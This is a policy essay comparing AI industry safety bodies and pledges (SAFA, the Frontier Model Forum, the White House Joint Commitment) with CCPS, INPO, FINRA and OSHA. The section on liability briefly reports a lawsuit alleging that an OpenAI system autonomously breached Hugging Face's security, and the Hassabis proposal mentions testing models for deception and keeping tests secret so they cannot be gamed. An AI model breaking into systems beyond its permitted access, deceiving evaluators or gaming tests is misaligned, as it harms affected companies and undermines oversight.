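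### What stands behind guidance for AI

As of December 2026, lawmakers have set much higher maximum fines for AI developers than OSHA can impose for a single violation:

| Law | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining powers since August 2026 |

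For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The state laws may still matter because a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy would embarrass it and help anyone suing it. But these powers are new, and OSHA's history shows that a maximum fine means little if inspectors seldom visit. Neither state law provides for routine inspections of developers. The European Commission can examine models and order recalls, which is closer to the power to close a plant.

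Courts are beginning to deal with liability. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action against OpenAI over a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the breach violated a California computer crime law and that OpenAI cannot excuse itself because its system acted autonomously. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, bars developers from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply. That uncertainty might make developers more cautious, but it also makes it hard for them to work out which precautions would protect them from liability.

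Insurers have partly withdrawn from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, but an insurer that has excluded AI from a policy has no financial reason to ask how the customer tests its models.

No government is known to have created an accident investigator for general-purpose AI. The National Transportation Safety Board can examine crashes involving self-driving software, but its remit doesn't cover a language model that breaks into a company's servers. At Texas City, government investigators established that managers had ignored warnings. In the Hugging Face case, Duball writes that the public learned from emails seen by *The New York Times* that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months earlier. A newspaper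 can investigate well, but it depends on leaks and cannot order a company to hand over its logs.

### What became of the promises

In 2000, after several accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, BP's chief executive made a sincere-sounding promise in the company magazine that BP would learn the lessons. British regulators told BP that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, but BP kept rewarding managers mainly for low injury rates. The injury rate at its Texas City refinery was only a third of the industry average before the 2005 explosion there.

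In September 2023 Anthropic made one of the firmest promises in AI when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. It also said that it was difficult to measure whether a model had become dangerous, and cited the lack of government action. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

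The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is needed most when rivals are close behind. Anthropic at least changed its policy in public, whereas supervisors at Texas City signed off checks that nobody had done. Under California's law, a developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, but it can lawfully escape an inconvenient promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

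Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in November, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause, so the promise was evidently not the only thing that could make the company slow down. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and no rule prevented it from ending the delay early.

The White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The White House announced no means of enforcing it.

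Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that reducing the risks would take robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments a start.

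AI developers' safety pledges have since become more specific. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. Officials call the deadlines binding, but nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines do make failure easier to see than a promise to be responsible would, because reporters can ask on 1 January whether a company has an outside evaluator. It will take longer to establish whether the evaluator has enough access to find anything.

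The Dumfries House Principles, announced in Britain in early December, are looser. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Negotiations began after King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a conference organisation, drafted the text. The ten principles commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding. A court could enforce little in them, because almost any developer could claim to meet them. At most, employees and the public can quote them when a company behaves badly.

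### Does guidance without sanctions help?

Guidance can help a company that wants to be safe but does not know how. The owners of T2 Laboratories might have saved their plant if they had read about runaway reactions. Guidance also helps people inside a large company argue with their managers. BP's training staff at Texas City asked for simulators so that operators could practise emergencies. Managers refused because of the cost, although BP's Cherry Point refinery had reported good results with simulators. One BP site therefore benefited from knowledge that another did not use, even though the threat of punishment from CCPS was the same at both.

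The argument against relying on guidance is that it can make a dangerous plant look safe. When OSHA withdrew its 1992 citation against Amoco, the company referred to an industry guide that listed 16 causes of excess pressure, but not overfilling a vessel with liquid. Amoco could point to recognised good practice while leaving in place the kind of equipment that later killed 15 people.

The guide on where to put buildings had a different flaw. It usually measured a building's occupancy as an average over a year. Suppose 20 people work 40 hours a week in a trailer for eight weeks. Their 6,400 hours average out to only 123 hours a week over the year, below the 200 to 400 at which the guide suggested a closer look. The guide also suggested limiting the number of people present at one time, but a company could set that limit as high as 40. The trailer could pass both tests while standing next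 to a hazardous unit. One of the Board's investigators, quoted in EHS Today's *CSB*, said that the industry's guidelines had not predicted the damage the trailers suffered. The blast damaged some trailers nearly 1,000 feet away.

Both flaws were in petroleum industry guides, not CCPS's books, and the petroleum institute corrected the one on trailers after the accident. Ignoring both guides might not have made a company any safer. But better guidance would not have fixed what consultants at Texas City called a "check the box" habit, in which staff completed the paperwork for a safety measure and then forgot about it.

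An AI developer could fall into the same habit. It could appoint a safety team by 31 December, hire an evaluator and form a board committee, and still release a model that its own security staff had warned about. The agreement might then do some harm if it persuaded legislators that they didn't need to act. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. But Congress was already deadlocked, so the agreement may have displaced very little legislation.

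An outsider with access to BP's unit could have noticed the unreadable sight glass within minutes, regardless of the paperwork. But access alone might not have been enough. Ten months before the tank at the Longview paper mill failed, an inspection contractor had found it "not fit for continued service", according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026).

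## Industry bodies that can inspect or punish

An inspection helps only if someone has to act on its findings. Two American industries have created bodies with more power over their members than CCPS has. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams into nuclear plants and reports what they find to the companies that run them. FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers and can expel a firm that breaks them, which usually puts it out of business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen FINRA as the model for SAFA but plan to launch SAFA without the law and government supervisor that FINRA depends on.

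### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there noticed in time, but the crew in Pennsylvania never learned of the incident. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own safety standards and have independent teams check them, and the companies that ran nuclear plants founded INPO before the end of the year.

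Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators and maintenance crews. Some team members are on loan from other companies' plants, so they know what a well-run shift looks like and can bring good ideas back to their own plants. The team briefs the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives have learned one another's grades at closed meetings. INPO bases its grades on what its team observes at the plant, whereas companies in Responsible Care graded themselves for years.

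INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. But the operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal rules normally require the owner of a large reactor to carry $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance and eventually its licence. Because the operators would share the cost of an accident, they also have a financial reason to want honest grades.

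INPO needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told Philadelphia Electric's directors that their managers were still not fixing the problem, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

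Peer inspection was also easier to arrange among power companies than it would be among most competing companies. In 1979 nearly all power companies had a regional monopoly, so a manager in Ohio lost nothing by showing a colleague from Georgia how to run a plant better. CCPS's members compete, and many would not want a rival's engineer studying a process that might be a trade secret. They also run very different plants in 49 countries. Few of these plants need anything like a reactor licence, and a company as rich as BP could do without outside insurance.

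The offshore oil industry tried to borrow from INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute on INPO's model, separate from the American Petroleum Institute because that body lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. Members must have outside auditors check their safety management systems, which is more than CCPS asks, but no mutual insurer enforces the requirement.

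INPO's secrecy makes its results hard to judge. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's reports confidential because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1980, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so the drop cannot all be credited to INPO. INPO and the NRC also both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

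### How FINRA gets its force

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA by law. From the mid-1960s, a brokerage could choose not to join FINRA's predecessor and instead have the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, supervise it directly. Congress ended that option in 1983.

FINRA's staff examine member firms, demand records and bring disciplinary cases. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the rules of a body like FINRA legally bind its members, and that a member that loses a case can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

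The SEC stops FINRA from being too harsh, since FINRA's rules need SEC approval. It also stops FINRA from doing nothing, because the SEC can add to the rules or delete parts of them itself, and brokers would rather write their own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot use that much government power on its own.

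CCPS could not give itself the power to shut a company out of the market, even if all its members agreed. Chemical companies that voted to exclude a careless competitor would risk an antitrust case. Brokers can do it because Congress told them to and the SEC checks how they do it.

FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects the main complaints. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional multimillion-dollar fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG may be inclined to find fault because it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, but zero is still surprisingly low for a body that oversees more than 3,000 brokerages.

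| | CCPS | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | No | In practice, to get insurance | Yes, by law | No |
| How does it check on members? | It does not | Visits each plant about every two years | Examines firms and demands records | Standards for testing and for outside auditors |
| What can it do to a careless member? | Nothing | Give a poor grade, which can raise premiums | Fine, suspend or expel | Undecided |
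| Which government body stands behind it? | OSHA and EPA, for some of the practices it describes | NRC, which can close a plant | SEC, which can change the rules | None |

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI developers from aviation and four from nuclear power. These lead to five recommendations for industry consortia, including the FMF, and two for national regulators. They find that consortia were key to making operations safer in both industries. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can also play an important part in AI by using the developers' expertise and resources.

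In March 2025, two months after the paper came out, the FMF's members signed an information-sharing agreement, which brought the FMF closer to a practice that both industries rely on. The paper may not have prompted the agreement, as the FMF had already tried sharing on a smaller scale. The FMF has not adopted anything like INPO's plant visits. It asks applicants whether they have a safety review process, but no member is known to let a rival's engineers in to check whether the process works.

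Airlines and nuclear operators also answered to strong regulators while their voluntary programmes were succeeding, so their success is weaker evidence that a similar programme would work for the FMF, which has no such regulator in its home country. The other consortium that Simpson and colleagues had in mind belonged to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. According to Kahn, one director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

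### Hassabis's proposal

By the summer of 2026, the US government was intervening in AI model releases without settled rules. A June executive order let developers volunteer their models for government review for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The same month, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

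On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body similar to the supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI that Thomas had suggested in April. Google had already adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. But Hassabis is a Nobel laureate whom rival laboratories respect, and he had briefed officials and other developers for months beforehand.

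In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described a body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

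Two parts of the plan would have made the body much more independent than the FMF. It would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them, and Hassabis told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on its board. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, and he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

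Kahn reports that one rival, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, endorsed the plan, and that two others, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it was created. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, accepted that a voluntary start might be practical but asked for a precise plan for making the rules mandatory.

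### The administration's plan stalls

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had decided what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or exactly what the SEC would do.

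Choosing the SEC made some legal sense because it already supervises FINRA. But its expertise is in markets, and Thomas points out that it lacks the knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, which has more of the relevant expertise, though it would have needed a lot of rebuilding first because of the turnover in its leadership.

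A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) noted that progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August.

Stan gives the reason as too little support within the administration, but doesn't say who objected or why. The objectors may have been the people who reportedly stopped another AI order in May. Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing of that order, which OpenAI had supported. But Musk and Sacks both spoke well of Hassabis's plan in July, so the same people may not have stopped the August draft.

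### From joint talks to SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's public call on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

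Nine days later the plan had a tentative name, SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan adds that SAFA would decide how developers should test models before release and report incidents, and who qualifies as an outside auditor. The planners had discussed several well-known people for chief executive. As of early December, SAFA was not known to have launched.

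Suppose one of the three companies finishes a new model and hires a SAFA-certified auditor. The auditor follows SAFA's testing standard and finds that the model will help a beginner make a dangerous virus. If FINRA's arrangements applied, the company would have to fix the problem or face a penalty, and could appeal to the SEC if it thought the finding was wrong. Nobody has announced what would happen under SAFA. The company might have to delay the model, publish the result, or only explain to the other members why it was going ahead.

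The government is unlikely to fill this gap soon. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order and the Joint Commitment, an unenforced accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

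### Speed and expertise against conflict of interest

The case for letting industry run such a body rests largely on who knows how to test these models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by former government AI advisers and a co-author, says that people who can do this well are the scarcest resource the body would need, and that more and more of them work for private companies. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but a private body could pay it. At that rate, the FMF's revenue for its 2025 financial year would pay for three engineers, so a body that tested models itself would need far more money than the FMF has had.

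An industry body could also change its tests quickly. Hassabis suggested updating them every quarter at first, whereas OSHA has barely changed its process safety standard since 1992. Companies may want some rules strictly enforced, because each rule costs some developers more than others. If Anthropic already meets a security standard that OpenAI would find expensive, Anthropic gains from its enforcement. This is probably the most useful effect of rivalry between members, but it works only for rules that at least one of them already finds easy to meet.

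One objection is that the companies would be paying the people who judge them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. It recommends that no AI company's money fund decisions about what counts as safe, though industry could pay for shared testing equipment. SAFA's members would presumably pay for its standards, which would go against this recommendation.

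An independent majority on the board can reduce industry influence but not remove it. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, yet Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren still accuses it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Thomas wants a similar majority for AI, and would require each independent candidate to have support from both the industry and independent governors. That would keep out people the developers cannot respect, but it would also let the developers block a well-qualified critic. It is not publicly known whether SAFA would keep the independent majority Hassabis proposed in July.

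ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the government rather than industry should be the main judge. The government would set binding standards and send examiners to check that every developer meets them. Accredited private auditors could help later, once there were enough of them to resist pressure from their clients, but the government would still make the final decision. This would solve the conflict of interest better than SAFA could, but it needs a Congress willing to pass the law and an administration willing to hire the examiners.

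### Rivals and open-weight models

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He has a commercial interest in this complaint, but it is reasonable. Three large companies could write a standard that requires hundreds of pages of documentation and a team of auditors. They could easily afford to comply, while a smaller company might have to spend a large part of its research budget.

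Hassabis tried to meet this objection by exempting models below the frontier and opening the body to any developer whose models qualified. Companies would then have a reason to dispute the threshold. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10^26 calculations, which only a handful have reached, and would let the government supervisor update the threshold because established companies would want to set it to their own advantage. SAFA has no such supervisor, so its founders would decide which of their competitors to include.

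Some large developers may stay out of the standards body. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta belongs to the FMF, so the two bodies could have different memberships.

Developers that release open weights pose a harder problem. A Chinese developer that publishes a model has no reason to submit it to an American company's standards body, and could not recall the copies if the model failed. Thomas would require American businesses that run these models for customers to use only models on a government register and to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. This would not cover people who run a model on their own computers, but most use is by businesses. SAFA could ask its members' cloud services to follow the same rule, though it would then be asking Google to turn away customers who had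 chosen a competitor's model.

### Antitrust

Writing a testing standard together is fairly safe under antitrust law, and engineers have done it for more than a century. It becomes riskier when competitors can use the standard against someone. In the 1970s an official of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a letter in the society's name implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the letter.

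SAFA would have more at stake than that society did. If its auditors failed a model from a company outside the founding three, the company could claim its competitors had arranged the result. A joint slowdown would be riskier still, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the reason is safety. Customers or excluded rivals could sue over it.

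FINRA can rely on the SEC's supervision to defend its rules against antitrust challenges. Thomas suggests two ways the government could protect an AI body. Congress could pass an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt. Without either, SAFA's lawyers will probably steer it towards standards and certificates and away from penalties, making it more like CCPS than FINRA.

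### Doing without a supervisor

One advantage of a private board over a government supervisor is that the president could not dismiss it. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any government supervisor to follow the politics of the party in power. Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes". An administration with that view could weaken a strict standard, and one that disliked a particular company could make it harder for that company's models to win approval.

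But a private body also needs some things that only a government can provide. Tests for nuclear and biological dangers may depend on classified information, and a finding that a model can break into military networks would itself be secret. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hassabis had planned for the national laboratories to help with such tests. SAFA could still work with the laboratories by agreement, as the developers already do with government testers, but the government could end the agreement at any time.

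The larger weakness is that members could leave. A company that failed an audit shortly before an important release might quit, and no law like the one that binds brokers would stop it. The founders could make leaving expensive by contract. For example, each could deposit $500 million and forfeit part of it if an independent panel found that it had released a model that failed the tests. Even that might not deter a developer that expected to earn billions from the model.

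Insurance gave nuclear operators a reason to inspect one another through INPO, and in principle it could do the same for AI developers. If developers jointly insured one another against a catastrophic cyberattack, each would have a good reason to send someone to check how the others tested their models. But nuclear operators had to buy insurance, while no law requires AI developers to do so, and ordinary insurers have been adding exclusions for AI. A mutual insurer would also struggle to set a premium, because nobody has yet had to pay for this kind of accident.

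SAFA's standards could still gain some legal force in California if developers wrote them into their published safety frameworks. A developer could later remove them, but doing so publicly would be embarrassing for one that helped found SAFA.

### What would be left for the FMF?

SAFA plans to do much of what the FMF already does. The FMF publishes advice on testing and outside assessment, and its May 2026 brief deals with incident reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make up half of the FMF's members and would be paying for both bodies. The FMF might lose their funding or, more likely, the attention of their best engineers, who have limited time for committees.

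The FMF would still have a useful job if SAFA became a real enforcer. Someone has to work out a method before anyone can require it, and drafting is easier when inspectors won't be enforcing the draft soon after. In the chemical industry, CCPS explains how to analyse a hazard, OSHA requires plants to do the analysis, and an inspector can check that they did. The FMF could similarly develop a test and let companies try it for a few months before SAFA decides whether to make it compulsory.

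The strongest reason to separate guidance from enforcement is that it encourages people to share information. An engineer who discovers that her company's filter fails badly will be more willing to tell the FMF if the FMF cannot punish the company. This is why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects pilots' reports. INPO both inspects and shares information, but it keeps its findings private and leaves fines to the NRC. SAFA would find it harder to keep its findings private if it also had to convince the public that its members were behaving responsibly.

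The record of the older bodies suggests that a technical body usually works better alongside an active enforcer. Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO for years and changed its managers only after the NRC had closed the plant. At Texas City, where OSHA seldom inspected, BP ignored both OSHA's standard and CCPS's advice. The owners of T2 Laboratories are the main exception, because they needed knowledge more than punishment. The FMF's members are more like BP because they already know the dangers.

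SAFA would be that enforcer only if its founders gave it the power to penalise them, and they have not yet said they will. Until they do, the European Commission is the only enforcer with broad powers over most FMF members' models. An FMF test that the Commission accepted as the state of the art would therefore carry more weight than the same test with a SAFA certificate, at least for models on sale in Europe.

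## How fast guidance can keep up

AI models keep changing while people write guidance about them. CCPS takes years to write a book and sometimes leaves decades between editions, which does limited harm because the chemistry stays the same. The FMF publishes short texts much more often, but it has not marked any of them as revised, and the models they describe change within months.

### How long CCPS takes

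CCPS does not publish an average drafting time, but its records give dates for two books. Gokhale listed *Guidelines for Integrating Process Safety into Engineering Projects* (2018) as being in its second draft review in September 2017, about 14 months before it came out. In the same list, Gokhale asked for volunteers to revise a guide to rechecking old hazard analyses. CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) appeared more than five years later, though the pandemic occurred during that time. Two books are too few for an average, but a full-length book evidently can take several years.

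Some of the delay comes from scheduling. Volunteers give only a few hours a month, and CCPS allows contractors about 30 days to bid. Henselwood (2019), in *CCPS Technical Update*, described a ballot that closed at the steering committee's November meeting, so an idea raised in December might have waited most of a year for a vote. Publication can add more delay after the text is finished. CCPS completed a book on preparing equipment for maintenance in 2024 and published it in 2025.

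New editions take much longer, as CCPS's list of projects and its annual reports show:

| Subject of the book | Latest full edition | What CCPS has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactivity | 1995 | Put an update on the 2019 ballot; still listed it as an open project at the end of 2025 |
| Contract manufacturing | 2000 | Released a short monograph in 2025, with a full book to follow |
| Risk-based process safety | 2007 | Approved a second edition in 2025 |
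| Hazard evaluation | 2008 | Started work on a fourth edition |

CCPS chose these books because they needed updating, so they are probably older than most of the books on its list. But the 2007 book is CCPS's central framework, and candidates for its professional exam are tested on it. In a reading list, CCPS (2024) still advised that "it always makes sense to start with" that book. If the second edition takes as long as the guide to rechecking hazard analyses did, it will come out around 2030, 23 years after the first.

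### Why old chemistry books still work

A mixture that could explode in 1995 can still explode today, and a plant may use the same reactor for decades. The 2019 proposal to update the reactivity book listed laboratory instruments and software new since the first edition, along with accidents that could serve as lessons, including the one at T2 Laboratories. An engineer using the old book would miss some quicker ways to find hazards, but most of what she learned about the hazards would still be true.

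Frequent revision would also have drawbacks. Companies would have to retrain staff at many sites, and a new procedure can cause an accident if operators misunderstand it. An engineer who has used one method for ten years can compare results across that period, which would be harder if the method kept changing.

CCPS's guidance goes out of date faster where companies change the way they work or someone is trying to cause harm. The planned edition of its hazard evaluation guidance is meant to cover cyberattacks and the remote hazard studies that became common after COVID-19. Responsible Care's Security Code has changed more often than CCPS's central framework. According to von Knebel, the American association cut the code from 13 practices to 10 in 2021, gave cyber threats more emphasis, and added crisis planning in 2022. AI safety guidance also has to deal with attackers, so most of it will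 probably age more like the Security Code than like a chemistry book.

CCPS has recently put more work into shorter documents. According to CCPS (2025), the organization updated 16 of its safe work practices in 2024. These are brief guides to jobs such as entering a confined space, and there are now 20 of them. In 2025 CCPS also released a monograph on batteries and the one on outsourced manufacturing, so companies that outsource production got some new advice without waiting for the book. Members seem to have wanted shorter documents for a while. One proposal on the 2019 ballot suggested a book of under 100 pages and added "KEEP IT SHORT AND STRAIGHTFORWARD". CCPS does not report how long the short documents take to produce, so the time saved is unknown.

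### How Responsible Care went stale

Dan Roczniak admitted that the American chemical association let Responsible Care "go stale" in the late 1990s. BBB National Programs' *Dan Roczniak* describes him as the association's senior director for the programme. After realising the problem, the association held strategic reviews in 2002 and 2009. That seven-year gap was at the long end of the five to seven years he recommended between reviews.

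The programme did change in the 1990s, when the association added voluntary reviews by other companies, and more than 60% of members took part. But Quality Digest reports that its board adopted sweeping changes only in 2002, after nearly 15 years of the original codes. Canadian producers were having doubts at about the same time, and in June 2002 they had Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, speak at their annual meeting about ways the programme was not working. Chartrand (2002), in *Responsible Care. Been There. Done That. What's Next?*, interviewed him afterwards for the association's members-only website.

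Responsible Care became outdated partly because the law came to require much of what it did. AI guidance is more likely to become outdated because the technology changes, possibly before the law has similar requirements. This is more dangerous, because a code that only repeats the law is still safe to follow, while a test designed for last year's models may miss what this year's models can do.

### How fast the models change

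ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of simple games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the leading AI models scored under 1%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
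| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the 100% score, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% on the standard setup.

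Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage over models, needing fewer moves to solve a game. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The test's designers had misjudged what models would be able to do within about six months, and a committee of safety experts could easily make the same mistake. The games have fixed rules and are far simpler than real life, and a high score does not mean a model can help make a weapon. But a safety brief that assumed models were poor at exploring unfamiliar systems would have been badly out of date by September.

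The ability also spread beyond the largest developers. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and anyone can download the winning programs and run them offline.

Counting new models gives a more exaggerated picture of the pace of change. Google DeepMind released four in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But the last of them, Neon, scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, and its main advantages were price and speed, so its release wouldn't require rewriting a safety brief. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a larger step, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 75 days later and scored five points higher.

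Authors cannot easily plan guidance around release dates either. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google was still testing a flagship model it had promised for June. A committee that had timed its guidance for that model would still have been waiting in September, after Google had released four smaller ones.

### The age of the FMF's texts

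The Frontier Model Forum published one issue brief in 2023, seven in 2024, four in 2025 and six in the first seven months of 2026. It also published four technical reports in 2025 and one in February 2026. CCPS could not produce books at that rate, but the Forum's documents are much shorter.

The FMF's list does not mark any of these 23 texts as revised. The FMF could have edited some without changing the date, but a reader would have no way to tell. Its brief on basic security practices dates from July 2024, and its classification of biological safety tests is still "preliminary" after almost two years.

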